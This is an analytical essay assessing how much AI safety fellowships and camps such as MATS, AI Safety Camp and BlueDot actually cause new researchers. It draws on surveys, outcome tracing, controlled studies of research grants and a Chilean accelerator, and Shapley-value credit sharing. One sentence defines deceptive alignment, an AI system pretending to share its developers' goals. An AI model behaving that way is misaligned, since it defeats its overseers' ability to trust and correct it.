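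A few alumni described a change of direction but weren't sure it was a good one. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. Another would have spent more time learning to program, but would then have lost about as much time to theoretical work later, so they judged the two paths roughly equal.

### Fellows who would have come for nothing

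In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and MATS notes that alumni have often said they would have accepted less.

Thomas-Walters thought this was possibly the most significant finding in the report. People motivated enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have entered alignment research without one, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects fellows and reporting that as the program's effect. This explanation is plausible, but the 30% figure supports it less than it seems to.

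An unpaid fellow would still have had a mentor, an office, a research community and somewhere to live. Willingness to give up two months' pay for these suggests that the fellow could not easily get them elsewhere, which is a point in the programme's favour. The answer shows that these people did not come to MATS for the money, but the survey had no general question about whether they would have done similar research without MATS. Some of the 30% may simply have had savings, and the other 70% may have needed to pay rent that summer but still have been certain to enter the field by another route.

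All of the alumni also answered after the programme, when they knew what it had done for them. Someone deciding whether to leave a job for an unfamiliar programme might have been much less willing to take part without pay.

### Tracing AI Safety Camp's participants

In January 2024 the research firm Arb Research published a study of AI Safety Camp that did not rely entirely on participants' accounts. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Sam Holton led it and wrote it up with Misha Yagudin, one of Arb's directors. Arb disclosed that Yagudin and its other director, Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp and had friends in the community. It described Holton's investigation as independent, but both directors and the camp's current organisers were invited to comment before publication.

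Arb began with a simple model of a research field:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation

Here allocation means how well the field matches people to projects. Holton and Yagudin argued that a short camp was unlikely to have a lasting effect on the last three factors, which all have natural limits and are hard to measure. They therefore focused on the number of researchers, and assumed that anyone already established got no lasting benefit. They did not try to assess research quality. The study is therefore about whether the camp creates researchers, and it would not count the improvement if a participant already in the field became twice as good.

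The main part of the study traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for participants to have published since. Of these, 48 had at least one publication in AI or AI safety. Arb found that 21 people (20.8%) had published nothing in these subjects before the camp and something afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. The camp's conversion rate would be 21% if none of them would have published without it. Arb considered this optimistic and removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after attending.

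Arb also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, from about 10% of the 249 people who had taken part. Four of the 24 (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. The 17% is also uncertain because Arb reports four pivotal cases in one place and five in another, and with 24 replies, one person changes the rate by about four percentage points. One of the five was Leech, Arb's own co-founder.

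Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and estimated, with 70% confidence, a conversion rate of 5 to 10% if the camp kept running the same way. Arb used this range to estimate a cost per new researcher. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading for AI safety already, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

With 8 cases among 101 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, even if Arb judged every case correctly. Arb may have misjudged some, because a person whose interest was already growing might well have published for the first time after the camp anyway. Arb acknowledges that the camp draws people who are already interested and may not have needed it. Without a group of similar people who did not attend, nobody can tell how many of the eight would have published regardless. The filter may also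 have removed real successes. It would exclude a machine-learning researcher who moved into safety because of the camp, and anyone who took a job that does not lead to publications.

### Would the result hold for a selective fellowship?

AI Safety Camp is part-time and online, and has admitted a far larger share of its applicants than MATS. One alumnus recalled that the camp accepted about 80% in 2018, while MATS accepted 4.3% in summer 2025. The alumnus thought the camp's main benefit had been encouragement to try, and guessed that about a quarter of the cohort had needed it. People who doubt whether they belong in the field are less likely to apply to a programme as selective as MATS, and less likely to have the record to get in.

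Selective fellowships favour applicants who have done relevant research, like the 13 people Arb removed from its count. Applying Arb's filter to a MATS cohort would probably remove a much larger share, which suggests a lower conversion rate. But three months of full-time research with a mentor is a far stronger intervention than a part-time online project, and might change plans that a camp would not. Arb's figure doesn't show which of these matters more.

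An introductory course is a closer match for the camp, and BlueDot Impact has traced the 342 participants in one on AI alignment that ran in 2022. *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of them already worked on AI safety when they joined. Two years later, after searching for people online and surveying alumni, BlueDot Impact counted 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

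BlueDot then reread the 105's applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety, because they either planned to do something else or had no plans. The other 85 already wanted to work in the field and had tentative ideas about how to get there. BlueDot credits the course with changing the careers of the 20 and speeding up those of the 85.

| Group | People | New to the field afterwards | Judged to have changed direction | Judged to have been helped along |
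|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, traced | 101 | 21 | 8 (8%) | Not estimated |
| AI Safety Camp, survey | 24 | Not estimated | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | 342 | 105 | 20 (6%) | 85 (25%) |

Statements people made before the course are better evidence than answers given afterwards, because hindsight can't affect them. The 6% is also close to Arb's estimate. But BlueDot was judging its own course, and it was slightly inconsistent, first saying that most of the 20 would not be in AI safety without the course and later counting all of them. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, during the two years in question, also drew many people's attention to AI, whether or not they had taken a course. Some applicants with no career plans in January 2022 would surely have made plans by 2024 anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course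 because the topic already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps it caused.

### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety when she audited the programmes and had not attended any of them. She used AI to search for the programmes' published claims, then checked each figure against the live page. The programmes included MATS, Astra, Anthropic's fellowship, BlueDot's courses and Horizon's policy fellowship.

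| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

The list of 17 counts Kairos and SPAR separately, although Kairos runs SPAR, and it leaves out Pivotal and GovAI. The audit also found that every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own reports. That is slightly too harsh, because Arb traced publications and BlueDot compared people's careers with their earlier plans. But neither had a comparison group, so the main finding stands.

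Thomas-Walters was sympathetic about the reasons. Most of these programmes are small and run by people with no training in evaluation, and those who think powerful AI is close would rather spend their time building than measuring. But almost all of the programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have much of what they would need to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. MATS's unsigned analysis, for example, draws on applications from five cohorts, including people it turned away, but uses only alumni's publication records.

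She also noted that the organisations with the most money disclosed the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had paid for an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least flattering estimate. BlueDot had raised $35 million and published a placement rate without saying how many people it was calculated from.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, while well-funded programmes had little reason to do so. He added that MATS is well funded and tries to share a lot of data. He also disputed that an independent assessment would necessarily be better than the existing ones. He said Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.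 In his view, judging a programme's impact takes a detailed understanding of AI safety research and strategy, and Coefficient Giving employs most of the grantmakers who have it. An outsider might count papers and jobs correctly but still misjudge whether the work reduced AI risk.

Several readers disagreed. One objected that people in AI safety often treat their field as an exception to ordinary rules, and that almost everyone accepts the case for independent evaluation. The same reader distinguished evaluators from grantmakers, who have to find the best available use of their money and can do so without measuring how much of an outcome a programme caused. Another thought that impact analysis was a different skill from knowing what is good for AI safety, and that few people in the field had trained in impact analysis. A third wanted Coefficient Giving to publish its internal estimates for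 every grant above $10 million.

Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal review. He doubted that anyone could easily hire such a team, and said he would fund one himself if it were not an obvious conflict of interest.

His point about expertise applies to the value of a fellow's research, on which specialists disagree, but much less to whether the fellow would have done that research anyway. Answering that question mostly requires finding out what happened to similar people who did not attend, and the unpublished investigations may include this. The funder has since given MATS much more money, which suggests that it liked what it found. But other donors and applicants cannot check the reasoning, and the decision might have depended less on evidence about fellows than on forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner.

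Kidd also said the 2024 figures were out of date and that MATS was working on a new impact analysis. MATS does not appear to have released it yet.

The bootcamp organiser ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, responded by publishing an assessment previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives the survey's response rate, tries to adjust for non-respondents, reports a full cost per outcome and states the method's weaknesses. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. Choosing them before the survey protects against picking the best-looking result afterwards. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

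### Starting sooner or changing direction

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to move talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get hired. He added that many alumni would not have been hired without it. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants it can. Those with a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, would presumably have taken it instead.

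This last argument is sound but limited. A person who accepts a place probably has no better offer that month, though they might still have got one by the end of the year.

MATS also has limited freedom to favour the people who need it most. Kidd describes its mentors, who are unpaid volunteers, as its main clients. They choose the fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with exceptional people. Kidd gave this as one reason for not admitting fellows by lottery. Thomas-Walters argued that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed anyway, so the programme may make the most difference to those who only just get in. Even so, a few extra months of work by an exceptional researcher could be worth more than several years of work by an average one.

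The value of speeding up a career, compared with changing one, depends on how long the work will matter. BlueDot does not say how much sooner the 85 started, but suppose the course brought each of them into the field a year early, and the other 20 would never have entered it. If everyone's work matters for ten years, the 20 add 200 years of research and the 85 add 85. If it matters for only three years, the 20 add 60 and the 85 still add 85. The two contributions are equal at four and a quarter years. Kidd thinks the field has only a few years before AI reaches human level, so it makes sense for him to care mainly about speed. Someone who expects progress to take decades should care much more about the people who would otherwise have done something else. These sums assume that the newcomers do not take jobs that equally good people would have filled.

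The evidence that fellowships save time is thin. ARENA reports that participants in one of its four-week engineering bootcamps guessed they would have needed 10.2 weeks, about six weeks longer, to learn the full material elsewhere, though none of them had tried to do so.

In the 2024 MATS survey, far fewer alumni said that the programme had sped up a publication than said that the publication might not have happened at all. Even if we count every speed-up of "more than six months" as a year and every speed-up of "one to six months" as six months, the average across respondents is only two months. This average leaves out any benefit to alumni who thought their paper would not otherwise exist. The programme could also have moved someone's career forward by a year without changing when their paper came out. MATS did not publish an estimate of how much sooner its alumni had started working in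 the field.

Thomas-Walters told Kidd that his emphasis on speed might make the programme easier to evaluate. The date of someone's first job in AI safety is usually public, so MATS could compare how quickly its fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected found one.

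## What have controlled studies in other fields found?

Awards for early-career researchers in other fields have usually increased recipients' later funding more than their research output. The largest gain in the studies below is about one extra paper in five years, and several studies found no increase. A package of coaching and contacts seemed to help start-ups in Chile, but money and office space alone had no detectable effect. Nearly all of these studies compare participants with similar applicants who were rejected, a comparison that the evidence on AI safety fellowships lacks.

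### Do early grants lead to more papers?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards fellowships to some researchers in the first years after their PhD. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for these fellowships from 1980 to 2000. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression produced a similar estimate.

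If one paper is a 20% increase, researchers without a fellowship published about five papers each. They evidently kept doing research, perhaps on a supervisor's grant, so the study measured the benefit of a fellowship over doing research some other way. Someone MATS narrowly rejects might go back to a software job and publish nothing, in which case a place at MATS could make a larger difference.

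*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) cites another study by Jacob and Lefgren, in which much larger NIH research grants, worth roughly $1.7 million, also led to only one additional publication in five years.

Stavropoulou and Viney's own study covers the UK Medical Research Council's (MRC) awards for people seeking their first grant as leaders of their own research. They followed 814 finalists from 2006 to 2016, of whom 408 won. They weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched in age, publications, previous funding and other recorded characteristics. Over at least five years, the winners brought in considerably more research income, but they did not publish more or attract more citations overall. This method is weaker than a comparison at a cutoff, because it cannot correct for anything the MRC's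 panel noticed that was not in the data.

Women who won an award received more citations than comparable women who did not, but there was no such difference among men. In interviews, 14 of 24 female award holders mentioned taking maternity leave during the award, and women valued the protected research time and the mentoring. An award may help most when other demands limit someone's research time. However, the researchers tested several outcomes in each group, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

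They also left out 45 unsuccessful finalists, about one in ten, who had won an early-career award from another funder. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring what an award does for someone's career, but it exaggerates what the MRC's decision changed, because those 45 found support without it. An evaluation of MATS that ignored rejected applicants who went to Astra would make the same mistake. (Viney works for UK Research and Innovation, the public body that includes the MRC.)

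*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that young medical scientists in Russia who won grants had no more growth in publications and citations than rejected applicants. The author found a small positive effect after combining this result with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, but attributed it to the growing output of young scientists who already published often, not to the grants.

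### Why winners keep winning

Early awards have a clearer effect on who gets the next award. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, estimated that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. For an R01, the grant that funds many American medical research laboratories, the increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points.

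The Dutch research council gives €250,000 grants to recent PhDs whose applications score above a strict cutoff. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Excluding the first grant, the winners received more than twice as much grant money as the losers over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

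The grant changed people's careers but had no visible effect on their publications, citations or h-index. A fellowship could likewise raise its placement rate without measurably changing its fellows' research.

Part of the funding gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for later funding. Among narrow winners, 59% applied for the council's next grant, for mid-career researchers, and 26% of the whole group won one. Among narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% of the whole group won. The success rate for applicants was therefore about 44% among earlier winners and 25% among earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with their own success rate unchanged, about 15% of them would have won, closing 5 of the 16 points between the groups. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the losers, the gap would have shrunk by about 8 points. This suggests that between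 30% and 50% of the gap came from the difference in application rates. Bol and colleagues found that researchers leaving academia or the country did not explain the gap.

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis for 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. They report that 26% of people who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who did not win early funding. Among people close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point difference therefore looks like a selection effect. The remaining 2-point gap is much smaller than the Dutch one and, on the near-line comparison alone, could be due to chance.

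Their broader statistical model, which uses all the applicants, supports the same explanation as the Dutch data. For an applicant of average quality, the estimated chance of applying again within five years is 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection. Reviewers, however, did not score people more highly for having won before. The smaller effect may also reflect how funders treat applicants who narrowly miss out. Canada's health research funder, for example, offers bridge grants to some strong unsuccessful applicants, and the gap there was less evident. The study is limited because many of the programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one, and because they could not see applications to other funders.

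### Can rejection make people better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to point the other way. It compared junior scientists who applied for NIH R01 grants between 1990 and 2005 and scored just above or just below the funding line. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among scientists who stayed active in the NIH system, the narrow losers published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'.

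But a narrow rejection also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points. If the weaker scientists gave up, those who remained would look better on average even if none of them had learned anything from rejection.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better. A rough calculation supports their result. If 12% of a group left, none of whom would ever have written a highly cited paper, and everyone published equally often, the share of highly cited papers among the rest would rise from 13.3% to only 15.1%. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure may teach people something or make them try harder.

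Traag and colleagues showed with a simulation that the test can still go wrong, because people may leave the two groups for different reasons. For example, a group of ten winners and a group of ten losers might each include five strong researchers. Six winners carry on, three strong and three weak, because success encourages them all about equally. Only five losers carry on, four strong and one weak, because the others take rejection as a judgment of their ability. Strong researchers now make up 50% of the remaining winners and 80% of the remaining losers. Removing one weak winner makes the groups the same size but raises the winners' figure only to 60%.

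When Traag and colleagues included everyone near the funding cutoff, even people who never applied again, funded and rejected applicants had almost the same citation rates after the first decision. One reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* noted that the apparent benefit of rejection seemed to come from only one of the six funders. There is little reason to expect a rejection from MATS to improve anyone's research, though a follow-up that traced only the rejected applicants who stayed in AI safety could easily suggest that it did.

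### Money, desks and coaching in Chile

Start-Up Chile resembles a hub more than any research grant does. It is an accelerator, a fixed-term programme that gives groups of new companies money, shared office space and often training. The Chilean government launched it in 2010 to attract young companies from around the world. Each round took about 100 companies, whose founders moved to Chile for six months. Each company received roughly $40,000 without giving up any shares. The programme paid half the money at the start and half after three months if the company still existed.

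A small minority of companies received extra support through Start-Up Chile's "entrepreneurship school". Companies could compete for a place two months into the programme, and about a fifth of those that competed got in. They met for 30 minutes each month with staff, other founders and experts from their industry, and they had to set goals and account for their progress. They also represented the programme at public events and met prominent guests, and Start-Up Chile advertised them on its website.

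*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) uses this arrangement to study two cutoffs. Outside judges scored applications to the programme, and the government mostly took the top 100. To get into the school, founders gave a five-minute pitch, and staff generally rejected companies with an average score below 3.6. Only 8% of companies that scored between 3.1 and 3.5 got in, compared with 54% of those between 3.6 and 4.0. Comparing companies just above and below the first cutoff shows the effect of cash and a desk, while the same comparison at the second shows what the school added for companies that already had both.

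| | Cash and office space | School, on top of cash and office space |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,258 applicants, 616 took part | 276 competitors, 59 got in |
| Chance of raising more money | No detectable effect | 21% higher |
| Average capital raised | No detectable effect | From $37,000 to $112,000 |
| Average number of employees | No detectable effect | From 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Facebook likes | No detectable effect | 23.8% higher |
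| Survival of the company | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

A simple comparison would have made the cash and office space look more helpful. Participants were 5.6% more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterwards, even after adjusting for differences such as the founder's age and the company's earlier fundraising. Among applicants near the cutoff, the difference was not distinguishable from zero, and whether the estimate was positive or negative depended on the method. Judges had probably picked companies that would have done better anyway.

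Money and desks may have helped companies even though the study detected no effect. Some top-ranked companies declined their places and the government sometimes favoured others, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. Any benefit to participants would appear as a much smaller difference between companies above and below the cutoff. The data were also thin. Only 9% of applicants answered the survey, and online searches found that just 2.6% of applicants had raised money from specialised investors. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee nevertheless calculate that most of their tests could have detected an effect. They think a more likely explanation is that the programme sped up both the growth of good companies and the failure of bad ones, which would cancel out in an average.

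The school's results are encouraging but fragile, since they depend on 59 companies. Two of the six main results were no longer statistically significant, even by a lenient threshold, when a single company was removed. Companies above the line were also more likely to have raised money beforehand, mostly from friends and family, but adjusting for this did not change the findings. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

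The larger difficulty is that the school combined help with prestige. A company that joined two months into a six-month programme might have had four half-hour meetings, and it would be surprising if two hours of advice tripled the money it raised. In an earlier draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance* (2015), the researchers speculated that access to mentors' networks and regular oversight were responsible, neither of which needs many hours. But investors may simply have been impressed that a company had won a place. Fundraising is the outcome a credential should affect most, and companies that raise more money tend to hire more people. Higher sales, which the survey also suggested, are somewhat better evidence that the companies had improved.

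A MATS fellow gets far more supervision than a company in the Chilean school did. If accountability was what helped those companies, research managers are the closest equivalent, and their low cost makes them attractive. A visiting researcher who only has a desk at a hub is closer to the companies outside the school. But hubs offer more than desks, and their members work on related problems, whereas a founder in Santiago might have sat beside someone in a different industry.

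Rejected applicants' alternatives differ too. Only 2% of the applicants Start-Up Chile rejected found funding from another accelerator, so the comparison was mostly between joining an accelerator and joining none. Someone who is rejected by one AI safety fellowship may join another.

### Mentors and colleagues

The evidence on individual mentors is weaker. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* describes a study of postdocs in which women whose mentors had a higher h-index were more likely to win an NIH grant later. These mentors may have taught them more, but successful mentors can also choose stronger postdocs and write more persuasive references. A similar pattern at MATS would be just as hard to interpret.

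The same article reports that longer postdocs are not associated with better academic jobs. This may not count against fellowship extensions, because people who struggle to find a permanent job may stay on as postdocs, which would make extra time look less useful than it is. The way MATS selects fellows for extensions has the opposite effect, making extra time look more useful than it is.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee discuss earlier work arguing that start-ups learn from one another's experience and that founders get better at finding opportunities when they mix with more active peers. They note that this research has had trouble separating the effects of accelerators from the effects of selection. Their own results offer only indirect evidence about the effect of colleagues. Every company in Start-Up Chile had neighbours in the shared office, and the combination of neighbours and cash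 produced no detectable benefit. But companies on both sides of the school's cutoff had those neighbours, so the school may have worked partly by helping founders make better use of them.

### What carries over to a ten-week fellowship

The best-supported mechanism is that acceptance encourages people to keep applying, a benefit fellowships seldom advertise. This fits the view of the AI Safety Camp alumnus who thought the camp's main benefit had been encouragement to try. It also means that a programme can discourage the people it turns away. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40% of near-miss applicants end up in AI safety, but 50% of each group would have done so if the programme had never existed. The gap between the groups is 20 points, but the programme has raised the fellows' share by only 10 points and lowered the near-miss applicants' share by the other 10.

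The evidence that the credential itself helps is more mixed. The Dutch winners did better in later competitions without having better publication records, which is consistent with panels being impressed by the first grant. But the winners might also have used the time that grant gave them to write better proposals, and the study of six funders found no sign that reviewers favoured earlier winners. AI safety employers may treat the credential differently, because they can set a work test or call the person's mentor, while a grant panel mostly reads about a person's past.

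Paying people who are already researchers seems to add few papers. There is better evidence for coaching combined with contacts and prestige, but it comes from one small study of companies. None of these studies isolated the effect of a computing budget.

A ten-week fellowship also provides much less support than most of these awards. Ten weeks is about 4% of the five years over which Jacob and Lefgren counted papers. If several years of funding add one publication at most, ten weeks of paid time should add very little unless the fellowship also changes what a person can do or chooses to work on. The difference is smaller for the many fellows who get an extension.

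There are reasons to expect more from a fellowship in a young field. The medical researchers had already chosen and trained for their careers, so these studies are almost no help in judging whether a programme can bring someone into a field. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that companies close to the school's cutoff gained more than the highest scorers would have, because they had more to learn and were less likely to find the same help elsewhere. The same could be true of newcomers to AI safety, at least while good supervision is scarce.

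Counts over five or ten years also suit a slow-moving field. If a fellowship brings someone's career forward by six months and changes nothing else, that person gains half a year of output, or 10% over five years and 5% over ten. A study of a few hundred people could easily miss a gain that small, though Kidd's case for speed makes it important. But AI safety papers appear quickly, so any difference would show up sooner than it does in medicine.

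## How much credit belongs to one programme or hub?

A programme or hub usually deserves less credit than it reports, but nobody knows how much less. Many researchers attend several fellowships, share an office with other organisations, and write papers with mentors who would have published something anyway. Each organisation can truthfully list the same person or paper among its successes, so adding up the lists counts some people several times.

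### People who attend more than one fellowship

In Clay's LinkedIn data, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The share was 29.8% at ERA and 32.3% at Talos. Among ERA fellows, 20.2% did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before. The pattern was reversed at MATS, where 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one afterwards. The most common direct links were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each.

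The real overlap is probably larger, because people often leave the less competitive programmes off their profiles. Some also attend the same programme twice. One reader told Clay that on average about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared them to students who do several internships before graduating. Attending twice may well be useful, but it makes the programmes' totals harder to interpret.

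One researcher described such a path in a comment on the Arb Research study of AI Safety Camp. After leaving a job, this person spent four months learning the basics and working on a camp project. The project's mentors were often at EleutherAI, an online research group, so the researcher began spending time there too. The researcher also took an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, then did two rounds of MATS and about a year of independent research, and had funding for another eight and a half months. One of the camp's organisers replied that the story would go into the camp's records.

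The camp, the course, MATS and whoever paid for the independent research can each report one person now working on AI safety, so their combined total would be four even though they all count the same person. The researcher said the camp was the start of it all, which is a reason to give it some of the credit. But the comment doesn't show whether MATS would have accepted the researcher without the camp, or whether the camp alone would have been enough.

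### A way of dividing the credit

Suppose 100 similar people are interested in AI safety. With no programme, 20 of them would enter the field, so each has a chance of 0.2. Fellowship A alone would raise that chance to 0.5, fellowship B alone to 0.4, and both together to 0.6.

If all 100 attend both, 60 enter the field, and the two fellowships together have added 40 researchers. There are several ways to divide those 40, and most of them give the wrong total:

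| What each fellowship counts | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who attended and entered the field | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| The people it would add if the other did not exist | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| The people it adds when the other already exists | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The first row uses the same method as placement rates, and its total is three times the true effect. The second row's total is too high because some people need only one fellowship and either would do, so both fellowships get credit for them. The third row's total is too low because neither fellowship gets credit for those people.

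The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both errors. It is the average of what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. If A comes first, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If A comes second, it raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2. Its Shapley value is therefore

A = ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.25

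and for B the same sum gives

B = ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.15

The two add up to 0.4, the joint gain.

Programmes can also depend on each other. Suppose a course teaches the basics and a fellowship is useless to anyone who lacks them. A person's chance of being in the field stays at 0.2 with either programme alone and rises to 0.6 with both. Each programme adds 0.4 when the other exists, so if both claim that gain, their claims total 0.8, twice the joint gain. Both organisations could honestly say that the person would probably not be in the field without them. The Shapley value splits the joint gain equally, giving each programme 0.2.

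Even a fair division of credit is a poor guide to what a donor should do next. In the first example, B's Shapley value is 0.15, but a donor who closed B and kept A would lose only 0.1. A donor who funds both programmes, as Coefficient Giving often does, needs to know how much they add together and how much would be lost if either closed. The division matters more when programmes compete for money by citing the same alumni.

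### Why nobody can work it out

The example needs four probabilities for the same person, who can experience only one of the four situations. For the researcher supported by four organisations, the same calculation would need 16 probabilities.

Averages over groups don't solve this, because the groups differ. People who attended both MATS and AI Safety Camp may have been keener than those who attended one, and MATS mentors may have picked them partly because of what they did at the camp. One programme can also help people get into another. If ERA helps someone get a place at MATS, that person might not have got in otherwise, and ERA deserves some of the credit for what MATS achieved. The probabilities also change whenever a new programme opens. A fellowship that was essential in 2022, when there were few others, might add little for the same applicant in 2026.

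Kidd similarly commented on the Arb study that it is often hard to calculate the Shapley values of programmes people attend in sequence. He suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own job, and giving the most money to whichever stage is limiting the supply of researchers. For instance, the job of both MATS and the camp would be to turn people who understand the problem into people who can do research and get hired.

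Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, rejected the idea of stages, writing that people's careers are not that linear. Some people had done the camp more than once, and one led a project one year and joined someone else's the next. The camp also takes people who want to try safety research alongside a full-time job, which MATS could not accommodate.

Kidd's suggestion would stop programmes from claiming credit for a person's entire career, but an evaluator would still have to know how many people would have reached the next stage without help.

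### Apollo Research and Timaeus

The same problem arises with organisations. MATS names Apollo Research among the start-ups its alumni founded. AI Safety Camp also lists Apollo, counting two founders and four other jobs there.

The CV of Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, supports both claims to credit and gives grounds for several more. Hobbhahn attended the camp and MATS, joined a reading group on AI safety and an introductory fellowship on risks of extreme suffering, received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Emergent Ventures, and worked part-time for Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Hobbhahn did all this alongside a PhD in machine learning at Tübingen.

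MATS probably deserves more of the credit for Hobbhahn's part than the camp does. Hobbhahn's MATS project was on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, and Apollo later tested models for deception. The camp project was a survey on a different subject. Hobbhahn also concluded that Apollo depended on MATS.

But Apollo had more than one founder. Seven people signed its launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023). Another Apollo researcher wrote in a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that the camp's sixth edition got them into the field, and that their research there still influenced Apollo's work. They thought the camp's counterfactual impact on them was probably high, because they knew of no other formal programme that could have replaced it.

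Both accounts may be right. Perhaps Apollo needed both a founder whom MATS had prepared and researchers whom the camp had brought in, like the course and fellowship that were useless without each other. It also needed money. According to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support*, Open Philanthropy supported Apollo in June 2023, within weeks of the launch, and gave it another $2.2 million in May 2024. If Apollo could not have existed without all of these, each contributor can say that Apollo depended on it, but giving each of them full credit would count Apollo more than once.

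Timaeus has a similar history. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, became interested in how AI systems develop during training while in MATS's third cohort and the extension that followed. Hoogland then helped organise two conferences that led to developmental interpretability, a research agenda that Timaeus pursues.

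In the 2024 MATS survey, the founder estimated that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year", but it is unclear who "we" refers to. If it means the founders, the year is their contribution to the field, and MATS deserves credit only for the part that resulted from its help. Even if MATS was responsible for the whole year, it deserves credit for about a year's progress on the agenda, not for everything Timaeus goes on to publish.

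Other organisations can also claim some credit for that year. LISA lists developmental interpretability among the agendas its residents helped develop during the MATS extension. But Hoogland's cohort started the winter before LISA opened in September 2023, so LISA's contribution was probably to later work. AI Safety Camp counts two jobs at Timaeus, and Open Philanthropy has paid $1.56 million towards its running costs.

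Follow-on grants have the same weakness as founding stories. AI Safety Camp reports that projects begun there later received $1.4 million, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. These grants show that funders outside the camp thought the projects were worth continuing. But a grant spends the field's money before it produces anything, and the donor will report the resulting research as its own achievement.

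A claim that a camp sped up someone's career is easier to believe than a claim that everything since depended on it. Ariel Gil, who works at AI Standards Lab, which began as a camp project, guessed that getting to full-time work in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp.

### What would the mentor have done instead?

A mentor usually helps with a fellow's paper and could have spent that time on something else. Counts of fellows' papers leave out the mentor's time.

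A mentor who takes four fellows for twelve weeks and spends two hours a week with each, the median at MATS in winter 2023–24, gives them 96 hours. Reading applications and interviewing might take another 40, for a total of about three and a half working weeks. In that time, a mentor who normally finishes two papers a year would produce around 0.15 of a paper. At MATS's average of one paper for every three people, the four fellows would produce about 1.3. The exchange looks excellent, though most fellows stay for an extension, which takes more of the mentor's time.

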